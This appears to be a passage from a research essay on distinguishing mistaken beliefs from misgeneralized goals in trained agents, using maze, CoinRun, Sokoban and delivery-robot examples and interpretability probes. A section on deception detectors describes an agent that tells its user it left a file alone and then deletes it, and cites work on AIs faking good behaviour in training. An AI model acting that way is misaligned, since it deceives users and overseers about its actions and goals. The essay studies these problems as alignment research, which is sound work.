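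An engineer looking for this agent's goal might well start with the critic, since it is the part that ranks situations. The critic's output would have led the engineer to predict, wrongly, that the agent would stop at the wall. That output is also a forecast of reward, so a high value at a wall where there is no coin is a factual error, even if an engineer might read it as a sign of what the agent wants.

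The test rules out the idea that the actor was heading for the wall, but the actor may still have been seeking the coin and walked through the wall because it wrongly expected the coin to be further on. Researchers could test this by placing a coin in plain view on the near side of the wall, slightly off the agent's path.

### The two mazes

In the first maze experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained the mouse with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

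The mouse may want to be in the corner, or it may want cheese and have learned in training that cheese is always in the corner. One way to test this is to start the mouse in the corner and put the cheese somewhere else. A mouse that wants the cheese should go looking for it if it can see that the corner is empty, while a mouse that wants the corner has no reason to leave. Staying would be weaker evidence than leaving, because training never taught the mouse what to do in an empty corner. Behaviour also can't show whether the network detected the cheese, which is one reason researchers later examined the internals of one of these maze networks.

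In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training levels were equally consistent with both goals.

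Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that lines in this maze were invisible to the agent about 50% of the time, and gems only about 20% of the time. This happened because the game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent gets it. So the agent may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line, but this can't explain the whole result. An agent whose goal was to reach lines would still have gone to the line in the roughly half of mazes where it was visible, and the real agent did so far less often than that.

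Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. This difference seems to arise because the agent receives each picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both.

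A red line on a black background doesn't show up in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will see a yellow gem but not a red line. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels, split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green ones. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Some of the remaining variation is harder to explain. For example, one agent preferred green lines to red lines, and red lines to yellow gems, as if it had also learned something about shape.

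The agent's apparent preference for yellow may partly reflect what it can detect. An agent that relies on the green grid might have the line as its goal but be unable to see a red one, or its goal might be anything bright in the green grid. A natural next test is to give the agent a red line and no gem. If it goes straight to the line, it can see it, and its earlier choice of the gem shows that it prefers the gem to the line. If it wanders, it may not see the line, or it may see it but not have it as a goal.

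### Keys and chests

In the last game, the agent picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

They describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. If the agent instead has a mistaken belief, it still wants to open chests but expects keys to be scarce, as they were in training. That would explain why it gathers spare keys, but not why it delays opening a chest it could open now, since later rewards count for less. To test this, researchers could give the agent one key and start it between a nearby chest and a second key slightly further away. If the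 agent wants to open chests, it should open the chest first, however scarce it thinks keys are.

The agent also occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Whatever its goal was, the agent was wrong about where it could find a key. An agent can have a mistaken belief and a divergent goal at the same time.

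### A definition with no place for beliefs

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition of goal misgeneralization. It asks whether an agent's path, or *trajectory*, $\tau$, looks more like the work of something pursuing a goal or of something that merely reacts. They call the first an *agent* and the second a *device*. The likelihood of the trajectory under each hypothesis is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

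Here $R$ is a possible reward function, $d$ is a possible device, and the two $\eta$ terms are their prior probabilities. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the agent is pursuing each reward function.

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues computed how likely an agent and a device would each be to produce a given path in a 20-by-20 grid. An agent heads for a single goal square, with some random steps. A device chooses its move from the type of square in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. They used hand-written rules, not a trained network, to generate four types of path: the shortest path to a goal in its usual place, the shortest path to that place after the goal has moved, random moves until the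 path reaches a memorised route, and the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

| Type of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit. The method correctly identifies the wandering path as the only one without a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose.

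The definition also can't represent a misinformed agent, because the agent likelihood depends on a reward function, $R$, but not on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese and wrongly thinks it is in the corner. It takes the shortest path there, like the second path in the table. The definition would classify this as goal misgeneralization and favour the corner as the mouse's goal.

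Adding a belief, $b$, changes the likelihood to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R,b)$. The misinformed cheese-seeker and a well-informed corner-seeker would still take the same path with the same probability, so observing that path doesn't change their relative odds. A test such as starting the mouse in the empty corner could distinguish them.

The gap comes from how Langosco and colleagues divide an agent into capabilities and goals. They say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. A mouse that is wrong about where the cheese is may understand both and be mistaken only about the current state of the maze. Because it moves competently, its error counts as a wrong goal under their definition.

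### Other definitions and their critics

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without assuming reinforcement learning. They count a model as *capable* of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little more training. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal instead of the intended one. This definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

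The requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal excludes some perceptual failures. If an agent's network cannot detect a coin away from a wall, and a little more training doesn't help, the agent fails because it lacks the capability. But the requirement doesn't exclude every false belief. A delivery robot with an old address is capable of delivering to the new one and is easy to tune, so it would still count as having a misgeneralized goal.

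The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization* raises the same difficulty. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, a partner that knows the order often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they classify as capability misgeneralization.

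The agent may want to follow its partner, or it may want to visit the spheres in the right order and trust its partner to know that order. The agent observes its past rewards, so it could have inferred from the penalties that something was wrong. But its partner was never wrong in training, so it had no reason to learn that inference. Since the agent can remember an order after its partner leaves, a better test would be to let a reliable partner show it the right order and then bring in the anti-expert. If the agent keeps to the right order, it was using its partner as a source of information. If it follows the anti-expert, it either wants to follow or trusts its partner more than its own memory.

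In another of their examples, the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. The agent could see the whole grid, so it had the information that no monsters were left, although it may have expected more to come. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

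The distinction between capabilities and goals predates these experiments. Mikulik (2019) argued in *2-D Robustness* that a single score for how well a system copes with new situations hides an important difference, because a system can lose its capabilities, its alignment with the intended objective, or both. With some systems, we might even prefer complete confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

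In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, a reader asked whether any failure of capability isn't also a failure of the objective. Another commenter replied with the example of a robot that plans by searching for the actions with the highest reward. In a new place the search may be too hard, so the robot scores poorly on the reward its engineers wrote. An observer could still assume that the robot plans perfectly and infer some strange goal from its clumsy movements, but the commenter thought this went too far, since people usually have more information than that and can experiment with further training or different prompts. The robot is a clear case because its engineers know where the reward is and what it measures, which nobody knows about the CoinRun agent.

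Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects to the term "misgeneralization" in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He imagines two AIs that make people happy during training. One cares about a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but later leads it to lock people in cells and drug them. The other wants things like energy and memory, and in training those desires happened to balance out so that it made people happy. The second AI never had happiness as a goal, so it did not misgeneralize that goal. Soares compares it to humans, who invented condoms without ever having pursued genetic fitness.

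Steven Byrnes replied that "generalization" can simply describe what an agent does in situations where it wasn't trained, and that the "mis" reflects the programmer's view of the result. Another reader argued that the term refers to a goal that an observer ascribes to a system to predict its behaviour, not to a goal inside it. This defence is reasonable, but it means that diagnosing goal misgeneralization doesn't explain what went wrong inside the agent. In the same discussion, one of the people who worked on Langosco and colleagues' definition called it flawed in many ways, partly because an agent may have an inner world model that extends beyond the states of its training environment.

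### When agents learn the wrong target

Recent experiments have measured how rare informative training levels can be before an agent fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can do as well as possible at a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, and still do badly at the true goal, such as reaching the cheese.

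Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that the best possible score in any level is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it can stop at any policy within 0.01 points of the best, it can stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce a proxy-seeking agent whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall in average score.

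Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's *regret* is greatest. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret, so an adversary that selects for regret will keep choosing them. In the ideal case, an agent that comes within a small margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within that margin of the best score under any mix of levels.

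Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods in three grid worlds. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Training on high-regret levels usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. A version that estimated the best score from experience did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, where agents rarely achieved a high score by chance.

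These agents received an exact grid of data instead of a shrunken picture, so they didn't fail because a line or a piece of cheese had vanished from the image. Their networks may still have learned to disregard these objects. High-regret training would correct an agent that didn't notice the cheese as well as one that noticed it but didn't pursue it, so the training's success again doesn't show which problem the agent had.

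In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask which target an agent will pick up, given its training history. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a certain shape and colour, then trained most of them in a second stage with a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

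A single score for each object correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out test pairs, which of the two objects an agent would choose more often. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result in the second maze, and a cross was the most influential shape. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents placed much less value on the second target's new feature.

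Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. A list of ones and zeros, $\phi$, records which features an object has, and the agent values the object at $\phi\cdot Sw$. Training changes the numbers in $w$, while the fixed matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value. Suppose $w$ starts at zero, and $S$ gives crosses a weight of 2 and red a weight of 1, with no interaction between them. If the agent trains on a red cross, $2^2/(2^2+1^2)=80\%$ of the resulting value comes from the cross shape and 20% from the colour. The agent should then prefer a blue cross to a red ring. If it later trains on a blue cross, the shape already supplies most of the value needed, so blue gains little.

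The model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for little of the overall variation in the agents' choices. Brown and Young used one random seed for each training history, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference.

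An orderly ranking could come from differences in perception as well as from a goal. Suppose an agent values all objects equally but notices crosses most often, diamonds less often and rings least. If it notices only one object, it goes to that one, and otherwise it picks at random. More often than not, it will choose crosses over diamonds, and either over rings, as if it preferred them in that order. The matrix $S$ would then reflect how easily the network detects each object. Timing the agent in mazes that contain a single object would help, because an agent that reaches a lone ring as quickly as a lone cross is not overlooking rings.

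## What would make an internal component a belief or a goal

Opening the network does not automatically end the ambiguity. Engineers can read every number inside the delivery robot, but none of the numbers comes with a label that marks it as a belief or a goal. Suppose the robot scores each possible trip $a$ with

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_s b(s)\,w(s,a),$$

where $b(s)$ is an activation for each street $s$ where the customer might live, and $w(s,a)$ is the weight that connects this activation to the trip. The formula has the same form as expected utility, so it is tempting to read the activations as probabilities and the weights as values. But for any positive numbers $c(s)$,

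$$\sum_s b(s)\,w(s,a)=\sum_s \big[c(s)\,b(s)\big]\left[\frac{w(s,a)}{c(s)}\right].$$

If the activations go up and the weights go down by the same factor, every trip keeps its score.

Say the engineers find an activation of 0.9 for Elm Street and 0.1 for Mill Lane, each with a weight of 1 on the trip to that street. The robot may think that the customer probably lives in Elm Street and care equally about reaching her in either place. Or it may give each street a 50% chance but care more about reaching her in Elm Street. In that case, an earlier layer has already multiplied each street's probability by the importance of reaching her there.

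New evidence still can't separate the two readings. Editing the activations can't separate them either, because both describe the same multiplication and so predict the same trips after any edit.

### What can fix the scale

A forecast can help engineers tell whether an activation represents only a probability or also importance. Suppose training also taught the robot to forecast whether the name on a door will match the parcel, and the forecast depends on the same activations as the choice of trip. If engineers check past trips and find that the name matched on about 70% of those where the robot forecast 70%, its forecasts are on the scale of probabilities. If it now forecasts a 90% chance of a match in Elm Street, the activation of 0.9 is a probability and the robot is misinformed. If it forecasts 50%, the activation also includes some importance.

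The forecast for this customer can be wrong, as long as the scale holds in general. But the forecast and the choice must share activations. In CoinRun, the critic forecast reward, but the actor chose moves without using that forecast. Engineers can check for this problem by changing the activation and seeing whether both the forecast and the trip change.

Engineers can also set the payoffs of several goals themselves and solve for the probabilities, as Richens and colleagues do using an agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their theorem to partly hidden environments and shows that even less general agents contain enough information. But this method doesn't help engineers who suspect the robot has payoffs of its own.

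Finally, one scaling may make all the goals simple at once. Suppose the robot also collects returns and gathers signatures. If the 0.9 and 0.1 are its probabilities, it values reaching the customer equally in both streets for all three jobs. If it instead holds the true probabilities, 50% each, its goals for all three jobs must favour Elm Street by the same factor of nine. A single false belief is a simpler explanation than three goals with an identical bias, but this isn't decisive, because training could have attached extra value to Elm Street once, in a part of the network that all three jobs share.

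### How many explanations fit one network

Real networks don't have a separate activation for each street, so researchers have to propose which parts do what. They usually test a proposal by checking whether the parts reproduce the network's behaviour, or by swapping activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests.

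In one study, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to test every *circuit*, meaning every subset of its units and connections. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with more than 500 consistent interpretations on average. They then searched the network for places that could implement either of two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had many more explanations, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. But networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks, which supports testing a component on many tasks.

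It is still unclear how much this matters in large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not.

Swapping tests have a further problem if researchers are free to choose how they translate activations into beliefs, because a flexible enough translation can supply computation that the network lacks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the translation, and under fairly weak assumptions about the network, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm. In one swapping test, the task was to name the person who receives something in a sentence, and language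 models with random weights got a perfect score on the test even though they couldn't do the task.

Restricting the translation to linear functions, such as weighted sums, avoids this result. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, which some small networks do not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, so the assumption seems reasonable for now. If engineers need a very complicated translation to edit the robot's "belief", they may be creating the belief themselves rather than finding it in the network.

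### Finding a candidate belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements, all matters of degree, for calling something inside a language model a belief. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a claim leaves the belief unchanged and negating the claim reverses it. It should work the same way across subjects. The model should also use it to produce its output.

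Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a probe has found a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that scored over 80% at telling true statements from false ones. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

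A method that requires accuracy can still find a mistaken belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose establishing the method where the model is right, and only then extending it to cases where the model may be wrong. Engineers could locate the robot's address component using customers the robot reliably finds, check that the component affects its trips, and then read the component for the customer who moved. If the reading is Elm Street, that supports the mistaken-belief explanation. If the reading is Mill Lane and the robot still drives to Elm Street, that supports the divergent-goal explanation.

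Engineers can train a probe for addresses by labeling each activation with the true address. They have no equivalent procedure for goals, because labeling the activations would require already knowing the robot's goals.

### Telling the candidate apart from a goal

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example of a very simple system with something like a belief and a goal. The thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, so the heater runs. An engineer can stop the heater by changing either the reading to 75 or the target to 55, and the heater's behaviour won't show which one changed.

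Two other observations do distinguish the reading from the target. The reading follows the facts, so it falls when someone opens a window, while the target stays the same. The reading can also serve more than one purpose. If the same sensor also controls an alarm that sounds above 74 degrees, editing the reading to 75 sets off the alarm, but editing the target doesn't.

The same tests apply to the delivery robot. Suppose engineers find a component that stands for Elm Street and want to know whether it is a belief about where the customer lives or a goal of reaching the house there. They can send the robot a change-of-address notice or edit the component to stand for Mill Lane. They can also give the robot a job that requires avoiding the customer's address, such as hiding a surprise present for her at whichever of the two houses isn't hers.

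| Test | If the component is a belief | If the component is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gets a notice that the customer has moved to Mill Lane | The component switches to Mill Lane | The component stays on Elm Street |
| Engineers edit the component to Mill Lane, then order a delivery | The robot drives to Mill Lane | The robot drives to Mill Lane |
| After the same edit, the robot has to hide the present | Its trip switches from Mill Lane to Elm Street | Its trip switches from Elm Street to Mill Lane, or stays the same |
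| After the same edit, the robot forecasts whose name is on the door in Mill Lane | The customer's name becomes more likely | The forecast stays the same |

The notice can mislead engineers whether or not a component switches. A component that switches may only be a copy of the notice that plays no part in choosing the trip. It may also be the robot's current destination, which the robot works out from both its beliefs and its goal. A component that doesn't switch isn't necessarily a goal, because it may be a belief that evidence can't change. For example, a CoinRun agent that always expects the coin at the end of the level might have that expectation built into its weights, and no picture of a coin elsewhere would change it.

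Researchers can dispute whether channel 55 in a maze-solving network holds a goal or only the location of the cheese, because the delivery after the edit is the same in both columns.

Hiding the present is the most informative test, because a belief about the customer's address should send the robot towards that address when it makes a delivery and away from it when it hides the present. But the test needs a robot that can do both jobs, and a game-playing agent that has only had one task may have no second use for its beliefs. A robot might also keep a separate copy of the address for each job. Editing the delivery copy would then not change where the robot hides the present, and a belief would look like a goal.

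The forecast test has a similar gap, since the part of the network that makes forecasts may use its own copy of the address. The edits can show that the component concerns where the customer lives, but none of them reveals its scale, so 0.9 could be a probability or a probability multiplied by an importance.

Richens and colleagues also warn about circular reasoning. Researchers often conclude that an agent has a world model because it behaves sensibly after they edit the supposed model. But to expect sensible behaviour after the edit, they must already assume that the agent adapts well when its circumstances change, and an earlier theorem shows that adapting well requires a causal world model. So these edits are better at showing which component holds a belief, when we already think the agent has beliefs, than at showing that it has any. The component may have been a belief even if the robot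 drives in circles after the edit.

### A log of everything the system believes and wants

Chalmers wants researchers to go much further than testing one component at a time and pursue *propositional interpretability*, the attempt to explain a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a tool records all of a system's important attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then an 80% probability that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

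The argument for such a log is that a list of concepts leaves out what matters most, which is the model's attitude toward them. Researchers can already find activation patterns for millions of concepts in a language model. But if they find the pattern for an earthquake, they still don't know whether the model believes an earthquake has happened or has one as its goal.

Chalmers says the project can use looser versions of belief and desire, which even a thermostat has, so it can proceed even if critics object that AI systems have no minds and can't believe or want anything. A harder objection is that nobody knows how to fill in the goal entries. Chalmers accepts that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals. The rescaling argument is also a problem for the belief entries, because an 80% in the log is meaningful only if the tool has a way to fix the scale.

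### Putting behaviour first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that probes, as researchers now use them, can identify beliefs even in principle. Their main example is *acceptance*, treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. An accepted claim guides action, fits with other claims and is used across many subjects, so it can pass much the same tests as a belief.

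Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Engineers could raise the robot's penalty for a wrong delivery without giving it any new evidence about the address. A cautious robot may then check the door before leaving the parcel, whether it believes the address is right or has only accepted it. But if the component stops marking Elm Street as the customer's address, the robot had only accepted it.

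Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start from behaviour across many realistic settings. They borrow the argument from neuroscience. Biologists had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but they had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

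The best reply is that it is also hard to tell beliefs from goals by behaviour. Friedman and Duede cite an experiment in which language models gave their view on banning single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read or debated more about such questions, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This result is useful and doesn't require looking inside the model, but it leaves two explanations open. The models may have changed their estimate of the harm that plastics do, or how much they care about that harm. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, and the hidden-present test shows how to combine them with behavioural ones. Engineers edit a component and then watch what the robot does in situations chosen to separate the explanations.

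### Why a deception detector needs a theory of belief

Many researchers hope to build a detector that identifies deception from a model's activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet check whether such a detector works. Checking it requires examples researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal, so the labels depend on the model's beliefs and goals.

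Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants things such as food and safety, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. Researchers studying language models are often unsure both what the models believe and what they want.

Changing the prompt to find out what a model believes may also change the belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. In more theatrical scenarios, including one where the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it call itself Gemini again. A researcher who assumed that the model still believed it was Gemini would have called its claim to be Qwen a lie.

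One reply is that a detector could be useful before anyone settles what a belief is. A software agent may tell its user that it has left a file alone and then delete it. If a detector could predict such contradictions between what an agent says and what it does, companies would have good reason to use it. Smith and colleagues see promise in studying software agents, although they expect real incidents to be at least as hard to label as artificial ones. They also accept that a detector trained on simple lies might happen to work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody could show that it did without trustworthy examples.

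Smith and colleagues think that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does, so a belief does not need its own component. Their example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each of these moves by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. Failing to find a component for a belief or a goal is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks it.

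### Clean and messy goals

The tests in the table work best if beliefs and goals are in different parts of the network. In a 2023 report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness. A clean agent has something like a slot for its goal, and its knowledge and planning will serve whatever goal is in the slot. A *messy* agent gets its direction from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, which makes it hard to separate its goals from its beliefs and skills.

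Carlsmith illustrates how goals can be entangled with other traits by describing two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals but enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because his compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. Nobody could give Bob Fred's goal by changing one thing and leaving the rest of him unchanged.

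In a messy robot, a single component might slow the robot down near Elm Street, make it expect customers there and make it more inclined to stop. Editing the component would change both the robot's forecasts and its destination, so the results would fit neither column of the table. The robot might then have no separate belief or goal, at least in that component.

Carlsmith himself gives the best argument against expecting a mess. People can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that they have a planning engine that can serve many goals. An AI that does as well on equally varied tasks probably needs one too. Pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of situations favours habits instead, as with a bond trader whose instincts would fail in another market. On this reasoning, beliefs and goals should be easier to separate in an agent that handles many unfamiliar tasks than in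 one trained on a single game. Carlsmith still expects even AIs somewhat beyond human level to remain messy to some extent.

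## World models found inside trained agents

Researchers have found parts of a world model inside several agents trained on a single game, although such agents are a poor place to look for separate beliefs and goals if Carlsmith is right. Letcher and colleagues recovered a model of the environment from action values, but their method doesn't show where in the network that model is. Other researchers have looked for world models directly in the activations.

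Researchers might find several kinds of information inside a trained agent's network. *Facts* describe the present situation, such as which square a box is on. *Dynamics* describe what an action leads to, such as where the box ends up after a push. A *plan* is a series of actions the agent is going to take. Goals have been much harder to find than any of these.

### How a probing study works

An early example comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next move from a list of the earlier moves. They then tested whether the model had learned to keep track of the board, which it had never been shown.

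To get labels for a probing study, researchers replay each game on a real board and record what is on every square after every move. They then train a probe on some of the games to predict the contents of a square, and test it on the others.

A high score doesn't by itself show that the network represents the board, because a large enough probe could learn to compute the position from traces of the move list. Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as the same kind of probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network. Only the amount by which the score exceeds the baseline is evidence of what the network learned in training.

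In the last step, researchers intervene by changing the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the predicted moves suit that board. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to change the intended information without corrupting the rest. In networks that predict many steps ahead, the edit must also produce the intended sequence of later states, and its effect must differ from that of control edits that are random or aimed at the wrong target.

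Li and colleagues decoded the board from the Othello network and showed that this representation affected the network's predicted moves. Nanda and colleagues later decoded the board with a linear probe. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) extends the method to two networks trained to predict the next frames of the video games Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could read the state of the game from both networks, and interventions confirmed that the networks use this information. These studies found representations of facts about the games in networks trained only to predict.

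The same procedure can't find a goal that never changes, because a probe learns by comparing cases with different labels. A probe can learn to detect whether a square is occupied because the square is empty in some cases and occupied in others. But if designers reward an agent for the same thing in every level, every recorded activation gets the same goal label.

### A game-playing agent that plans

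In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play this game without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers, and in each layer every square of the board has its own set of activations. Before each move the network runs through its layers three times, and carries its activations over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels.

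The agent also behaved as if it were planning. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, as a planner with more time to think would. But they deliberately measured planning by its effects on behaviour, and many learned rules of thumb together might have the same effects.

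#### Probing for future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of the same design and looked for its plans. They labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or with "never" if it would not do so again. They also labelled each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both labels depend on the agent's later moves, so they could fill them in only after each level had ended.

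Bush and colleagues used probes that were too small to do much computing. To label a square, a probe computed a weighted sum of that square's 32 activations in one layer for each of the five labels, using 160 weights in all. They trained the probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would seem accurate. To correct for this, they used a score that counts each label equally.

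The probes did far better than baseline probes that received the board. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares barely improved them, though adding the neighbouring squares to the baseline's input helped it a great deal. This suggests that the network had already combined the relevant information from the surrounding squares and stored the result at the square itself.

Bush and colleagues read the probes at every pass through the network and saw plans form. Lines of predicted pushes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In some levels the network first planned a short route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent was made to wait for five steps, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

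For the intervention, they used levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe's weights for a label, $w_k$, form a direction in the space of activations, so adding them to the activations $g_{x,y}$ of a square pushes the network towards that label:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Bush and colleagues added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded 80.6% of the time in that layer, compared with 4.1% for random edits. In the first layer, they succeeded only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random edits.

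The agent still put every box on a target after a successful edit, so the edit changed its plan but not its goal. But the edit doesn't show why the agent gave up the short route. Either a false belief that the route was blocked or a newly acquired aversion to those squares would make it take the longer one.

#### How the network builds a plan

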